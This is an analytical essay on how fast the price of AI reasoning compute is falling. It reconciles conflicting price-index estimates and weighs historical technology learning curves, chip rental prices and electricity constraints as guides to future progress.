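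Roodman and Bye's first example contains a mistake. They write that OpenAI released o3 on 31 January 2025, that it could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna matched this score just under 18 months later for 0.04 cents. But OpenAI released o3-mini that day (OpenAI, 2025), and Epoch AI's own records date o3 to 16 April. It is unclear which model cost 30 cents a question.

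The reported 725-fold fall works out to about 80-fold a year if it began in January and about 160-fold a year if it began in April.

OpenAI announced Luna, the later model in the comparison, on 26 June 2026 and cut its price by 80 per cent on 30 July, just under 18 months after o3-mini's release. The 0.04-cent figure almost certainly includes that cut, because 0.04 cents would have bought only about 67 tokens of output at Luna's original price. Without the cut, the fall would have been about 145-fold. Roodman's average of 13 times a year uses many more observations, so it does not depend on this example.

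### Why a 13-fold fall and a 40 per cent fall can both hold

A 13-fold fall is a drop of 92 per cent, so Roodman's figure and Zhu's look incompatible. In August 2026, Zhu first reported an annual fall of 52 per cent, but that version took its August prices from a different source, and the switch caused most of that month's apparent fall. The November revision uses data only up to July and estimates an annual fall of about 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent.

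The two studies differ mainly because one tracks the price of the cheapest model and the other tracks the average price. Suppose four equally capable models cost $10 per million tokens, and a fifth, just as capable, arrives at 77 cents. The lowest price falls 13-fold, but the average (the geometric mean) falls only 40 per cent, from $10 to about $6. These numbers were chosen to match the two studies, but old models do often stay on sale at nearly their old prices.

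In Zhu's data, the fall in prices depends heavily on new models. Models already on sale became only 7 per cent cheaper a year. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. A customer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears may see prices fall at close to Roodman's rate, while one who keeps using the same model gets almost none of the saving.

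But this does not explain the whole gap. Zhu also tracked the token price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, which fell by only 37 per cent a year at one level and 57 per cent at a higher one. Part of the remaining difference is probably because Roodman counts the saving when a model answers a question with fewer tokens, while Zhu's main index does not. The choice of models also matters. Among 56 models with usage records from one marketplace in 2025, Zhu's quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year, or about 21-fold when heavily used models were given more weight.

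Adjusting for capability adds further uncertainty. Zhu's audit found that, for six of the ten tests linking older and newer models, the questions may have been in some models' training data. Removing those tests barely changed the ranking of models but reduced the estimated annual price fall to between 29 and 32 per cent, depending on the statistical method. A price index depends on the size of the gaps between models as well as their ranking, and the gaps vary much more from test to test than the ranking does.

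Zhu's August version also reported that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, which would have strongly supported Ord. The revision withdraws that result. Zhu had token counts only from the summer of 2026, and the task data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options. These data are therefore too limited to confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

### Cheap tokens, expensive answers

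Gundlach and colleagues point out that a model with a lower list price can cost more to use because it may write many more tokens. According to Denain, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27 per cent on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to do the same that December. The total cost fell only about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much as an o4-mini token.

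For open-ended work, the cost also includes failed attempts and the time a person spends checking the result. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that the price of completed, checked work probably falls much more slowly than the price of achieving a given test score. That seems likely wherever a person still has to approve each answer, though none of these studies measures it.

Prices also depend on what companies choose to charge. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched its small model, Luna, at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, then cut those prices to 20 cents and $1.20 five weeks later, in summer 2026. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the mid-range Terra became 20 per cent cheaper the same day. OpenAI said it was passing on savings after GPT-5.6 helped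 make the company's systems more efficient.

Competition must have influenced the size and timing of the cut. Woolf observes that Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese rival, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. By August, Google and Anthropic had also cut or frozen prices, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other in September.

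Such cuts may mean that investors are paying part of the customers' bills. Nils Lehr, another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, suggested that the price curve would be much flatter if it included AI companies' losses. Nobody has published that calculation, but subsidies would have to be enormous to explain most of the decline. A 13-fold yearly fall amounts to about 2,200-fold over three years. If subsidies and real savings had each lowered prices about 47-fold, companies that began by charging their full costs would now be charging about 1/47 of their current costs.

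The open-weight models are better evidence that most of the decline is real. Companies that only host these models have no training costs to recover and less reason to sell at a loss, yet the cost of using the models still fell more than fourfold a year. Subsidies could still make today's prices misleading. If a company sells at half its costs and its investors stop covering the losses, it will have to double its prices. At a fivefold yearly decline, technical progress would offset that increase in about five months.

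### Progress on a fixed budget

Although prices have fallen, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year on GPQA Diamond, AIME and SWE-bench Verified. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

This is some evidence against Greenblatt's view, because the costs rose on fixed sets of questions. But each record series contains only five to seven models, and the period includes the one-time switch to reasoning models, so the figures cannot show whether costs would keep rising at that rate afterwards.

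Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen if the cost of running each test had stayed the same. The models with the best value for money would have improved at about half the observed rate on GPQA Diamond, but only about 15 per cent more slowly on AIME.

The AIME result seems to contradict Ord, who attributed 92 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on the same test to longer reasoning. Ord compared two models released a few months apart, when users had to pay in full for the extra reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues followed many models over nineteen months, long enough for later models to reach the same scores more cheaply. On AIME, a model costing 10 cents to run could match the score a $1 model had achieved about three months earlier.

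Cheaper reasoning could therefore sustain most of the improvement on mathematics without a larger budget, though with a short delay. It could sustain only about half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond, where the best performance available below a given cost had levelled off by late 2025. Gundlach and colleagues did not cover newer tests of long, multi-step tasks, which they describe as becoming prohibitively expensive to run.

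## Which conditions change when the successor is reasoning compute

Most of the successors in the historical cases were machines, plants or fuels that people had to build or make before using them. Reasoning compute is extra running time on machines that already exist, which removes several causes of the long delays in the record. But it also has much in common with the successors that disappointed, and the record is a better guide on those points.

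| Condition | Closest past cases | The record as a guide |
|---|---|---|
| A new version takes months | Reactors and EUV took decades | Worse, especially on delays |
| Customers can buy a few cents' worth | A synthetic fuel plant cost billions | Worse on speed of adoption |
| It runs on installed chips | Multicore chips came from existing factories | Worse at first, better once spare chips run out |
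| It adds to the incumbent | Immersion extended optical printing | Worse where the successor was a rival |
| Each equal gain costs several times more | Drug screening | Better |
| The cost returns with every use | Synthetic fuel and ethanol | Better, going by the fuels |
| It works best where a computer can check the answer | Drug discovery | Better outside mathematics and programming |
| Growth needs more chips and electricity | Most of the hardware and energy cases | Better |

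### Small units and fast learning

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether small units help energy technologies spread and get cheaper. It compared technologies ranging from household devices to power stations by the size and cost of a single unit. The smaller ones took less time to go from 1 to 50 per cent of their market, had fewer parts, wore out sooner and became cheaper faster as production grew. A short life helps because each replacement is a chance to sell a better version.

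These relationships vary a lot in strength. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in each measure that unit size or cost accounts for:

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Technical lifetime | 0.80 |
| Number of component parts | 0.77 |
| Fall in cost per doubling of total capacity | 0.33 |
| Fall in cost per doubling of the number of units | 0.33 |
| Time from 1 to 50 per cent of the market | 0.22 |

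Unit size is therefore a weak predictor of adoption and cost. Cars, for example, are small compared with power stations, but they spread slowly because they required big changes in roads and in how people lived. Wilson and colleagues also note that they left out other influences on adoption, such as profitability.

Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020), in *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies*, collected published learning rates for 41 technologies. A learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time total installed capacity doubles:

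cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^n

The learning rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher for every tenfold reduction in unit size. Technologies with units below 10 kilowatts typically had rates above 17 per cent, and those with units above 100 megawatts had rates below 11 per cent. If two technologies start at the same cost, then after 20 doublings the one with a rate of 11 per cent is four times as expensive as the one with a rate of 17 per cent. But unit size again accounted for only 22 per cent of the variation, and Sweerts and colleagues warn that it may be wrong to compare appliances, storage and power supply on a single trend line.

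By this standard an AI chip is a small unit. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle has 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 1.6 kilowatts for each. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or 1.7 doublings a year. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, computation would become about 32 per cent cheaper each year. Gundlach and colleagues found a fall of about 30 per cent a year for chips, although the match may be a coincidence.

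This kind of learning can explain little of the fall in AI prices. By the same calculation, with chip capacity doubling 1.7 times a year, Roodman's 13-fold yearly fall would require a learning rate of 77 per cent. The highest rate among the 41 technologies was 39 per cent, for central air conditioners. The number of answers sold has probably doubled more often than chip capacity, which would lower the required rate. Even so, most of the fall must have come from software, which the energy studies do not cover.

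### Simple designs and identical copies

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, attribute learning rates to a technology's design rather than its size. According to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020), they studied 12 low-carbon technologies and argued that costs fall slowly when a design is complex or needs adapting to each site.

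In an interview with Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggested judging a technology's complexity by whether replacing one part forces an engineer to change many others. A phone can take a bigger battery without other changes, but a wind turbine with much longer blades would eventually fall over. Solar panels have few parts and are nearly the same everywhere, while nuclear plants have many interacting parts and designs that vary with the site and local regulations.

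Schmidt added that a simple product still needs a fairly complicated manufacturing process to become much cheaper. Making a solar panel takes hundreds of steps, and engineers can improve each of them. Making a stone axe takes about five, so there is little to improve.

Reasoning models are highly standardised, since a developer trains a model once and serves every customer with identical copies. Developers can also save money on running a model in many places, including the chip, the software, the model's size and the length of its answers. Reasoning models look more like reactors in their complexity, because developers often have to train a model to find out what a change will do, although unlike reactor builders they can try again within months.

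This scheme is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, and Malhotra and Schmidt call for a more systematic way to place technologies on their two scales. Large, complex technologies can also become cheaper with experience under the right conditions. The Breakthrough Institute's *Apples to Apples to Atoms* cites South Korea, where a single utility designed, built and operated all the reactors, usually in pairs and often with four to eight on one site.

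### Months per attempt

A nuclear plant can take ten years from feasibility study to start-up, so testing a new idea can also take ten years, as Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* points out. DeepSeek released its answer to o1 in four months. Claude Fable 5.2 came five months after Fable 5 and set a new record of 174 on the ECI, which Epoch AI describes as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. (Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method that month, so the score may not be strictly comparable with Fable 5's 162.5.)

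The most consistent finding in the historical cases was that successors arrived later than predicted, and this finding is the least likely to apply to reasoning compute. A disk maker had to show that a heated recording head would survive for years, while a developer can run a new model through most tests in days. A developer that chooses a bad training method loses months, and rivals' results soon show whether another method works better.

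This advantage will probably shrink as models take on longer jobs. Reinforcement learning can reward an attempt only after it has finished, so training on month-long projects would be much slower than training on exam questions.

Reasoning compute also started quickly because o1 could run on chips that were already installed and didn't need a new kind of processor. Once developers have used their spare chips for longer answers, further growth requires new chips.

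### Adding to pretraining

X-ray printing had to beat optical printing, but a reasoning model starts from a pretrained model. Progress in pretraining therefore also helps reasoning, because a better starting model generally makes each token of reasoning more useful.

Immersion and multiple patterning are closer precedents for reasoning compute than X-ray lithography, since both built on existing optical machines. Most of the fourteen scored successors were rivals to an incumbent, so their low success rate is a poor guide to how reasoning compute will do. However, reasoning and pretraining still compete for chips.

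### What a fixed budget buys

The advantages described so far help explain why reasoning compute spread quickly. Whether it can keep raising scores depends more on its returns, which grow roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used.

Suppose that each equal step in score needs ten times as much reasoning as the one before. A user with a fixed budget can afford the next step once reasoning has become ten times cheaper:

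steps per year = log₁₀(factor by which the price falls each year)

The answer depends heavily on which estimate of the price fall is right:

| Yearly fall in price | Basis | Steps per year | Years per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Roodman | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, progress in algorithms alone | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| 52 per cent | Zhu, first version | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| 40 per cent | Zhu, revised | 0.22 | 4.5 |

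How fast prices fall also depends on the subject. Roodman and Bye report that prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems and 7- to 10-fold a year on games. These rates allow about 1.2 to 1.3 tenfold steps a year in mathematics and 0.8 to 1.0 in games.

A growing budget buys extra steps. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023, and its growth at fourfold a year. Much of the increase probably went on serving more customers and on training. If spending on each question also grew fourfold a year, that would add 0.6 steps a year, but each question would cost about 1,000 times as much after five years.

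Customers may already have stopped raising their budgets. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) cites figures from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, showing that businesses used more tokens in August and September 2026 but their spending on them stayed flat. Two months of data from one company's customers is thin evidence, but it makes a fixed budget a reasonable assumption for the example.

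### Prices at the frontier

The 13-fold figure measures how fast a score gets cheaper after some model has reached it. The example works only if the cost of beating every existing score falls at the same rate, which the figure does not show.

Some savings apply at the frontier. Cheaper chips help with both easy and hard questions, and software that needs less computation per token usually does too. But if a 30 per cent yearly fall in chip costs were the only saving, a step would take about six and a half years.

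Other savings depend on a model already being able to do the task. Distillation needs a larger model that can do it, and competition cuts the premium on a capability only after a second company offers it. The price studies count these savings together with the others, so even the 3-fold rate for algorithms may be too high for new records.

Gundlach and colleagues found that record-setting runs became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, which suggests that developers have achieved part of their progress by spending more. This finding fits the example better than Roodman and Bye's finding that the cost of matching a newly reached score fell 75-fold in the first year. That fall doesn't solve the problem, because it starts only after the record is set.

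### Paying for every answer

Reasoning costs money for every answer, so it is more like fuel than a printing machine. The energy cases are therefore a better guide to this cost than the hardware cases, and they show that a product can work and still be too expensive to use widely.

Users of reasoning compute have more ways to save money than buyers of fuel did. They can reserve long reasoning for hard questions and use a cheaper model for the rest. They can also reuse results, since a program that took a lot of reasoning to write can run many times without further reasoning. The recurring cost therefore matters most for tasks that need new reasoning every time.

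### Cheap attempts need a cheap check

Falling prices let a user make more attempts at a problem, which is very useful if a computer can recognise the right answer. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a 5 per cent success rate, 50 attempts give a 92 per cent chance of at least one right answer. But a user who cannot tell which answer is right, and picks one at random, still has only a 5 per cent chance. If an expert has to spend ten minutes checking each answer, checking all 50 takes more than eight hours, even if tokens become cheaper.

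Drug companies had the same difficulty when mass screening gave them more candidates than they could reliably judge with laboratory tests. AI shows signs of it too. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that none of the six models it had tested on real tasks from its own work met its standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on its capability index. The record of drug discovery is therefore useful for predicting how far cheaper reasoning will help with professional work, but much less useful for mathematics and programming.

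### Chip rents rise while token prices fall

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the price of renting AI chips rose in 2026 while the price of tokens fell. The cloud company Nebius, for example, raised its hourly price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October and its price for the newer B300 from $7.85 to $9.50. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* gives the increases as 17 and 21 per cent.

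Many customers pay less than Nebius's prices. In mid-October an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour according to an index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

Token prices, by contrast, fell. An index from the data company Silicon Data dropped 54 per cent, from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to under a dollar in October. Ramp's index of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic fell 48 per cent from its February peak. Phillips attributes the falls to price cuts and to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models. Caching also contributed, because providers charge less when they reuse stored work from earlier in a long session.

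Phillips concludes that AI companies' costs exceed what they can charge by a growing amount. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from chip rents and token prices alone. If rents rise by 20 per cent and token prices halve, a company keeps the same margin as long as each chip produces 2.4 times as many tokens an hour. The indexes also don't measure the price of a fixed capability. The average token price falls when customers move to smaller models, even if no model has become cheaper.

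Rising rents are better evidence of a chip shortage. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Supply is growing quickly too. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

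Raw computing power understates the growth in useful capacity. Jason Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that a chip running a language model also depends on its memory and its links to other chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* takes these into account and finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computation. Even that growth was apparently not enough to stop rents from rising.

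In the worked example, if better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third each year but rents rise by 20 per cent a year, the price falls 2.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold. Each step then takes 2.5 years instead of 2.1. A rise of this size slows progress but doesn't stop it, even without the usual saving from cheaper chips.

### Electricity and large construction projects

Customers can buy reasoning in tiny amounts only because someone else has built a huge data centre. The one at New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI, and its 1.1 gigawatts of power is roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces.

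In Wilson and colleagues' sample of 350 electricity projects, larger hydroelectric, nuclear and thermal plants tended to have worse construction cost overruns, while larger solar and wind farms tended to have smaller ones. Like a solar farm, a data centre is made of thousands of identical units. But it may also need a new power station or transmission line, which brings back the risks of a big, custom-built project.

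Epoch AI's dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers shows that the leading machines' computing performance grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while their power requirements doubled each year. Performance per watt therefore rose about 25 per cent a year. If power requirements kept doubling annually from 1.1 gigawatts, a leading site would need almost 9 gigawatts after three years. Phillips reports that borrowing costs are rising and that opposition to AI-related construction was an issue in the November 2026 elections.

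None of this shows that a lack of electricity has already limited how much people can use models. The supercomputer figures cover the largest machines, which companies also use for training, and the rise in rents could come from a shortage of chips alone.

A rough calculation suggests that if the power supply stopped growing, work per watt rose 25 per cent a year and algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year, useful reasoning could still grow 3.75-fold a year. Each tenfold step would take about 1.7 years if the number of questions stayed the same, and longer if the number of users kept growing. The energy cases are a good guide to delays here, because reasoning that depends on a new power station has to wait until the station is running.

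### The best case for each view

People who think reasoning compute will be an exception to the historical pattern can argue that most of the failed successors still needed something, such as a mask, a memory or a working factory. Reasoning compute is already in use and has raised the rate of progress well above the old trend. Its developers can test a new idea in months and combine it with larger pretraining. Even at the modest 3-fold rate, a user with a fixed budget gets another step about every two years, and AI companies' budgets are still growing fast. If models also learn to check more kinds of work reliably, cheap attempts will become useful in many more fields.

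The best counterargument is that short cycles, small purchases and installed chips explain why people adopted reasoning compute so quickly, but not why its gains should last. Four past successors were already on sale when forecasters named them, and all four spread quickly, but none restored the original measure. The first reasoning models also benefited from cheap early increases in reinforcement learning and answer length, which cannot recur. Further gains have to come from cheaper computation, better methods or bigger budgets, but chip rents are rising and nobody has shown that prices at the frontier fall 13-fold a year.
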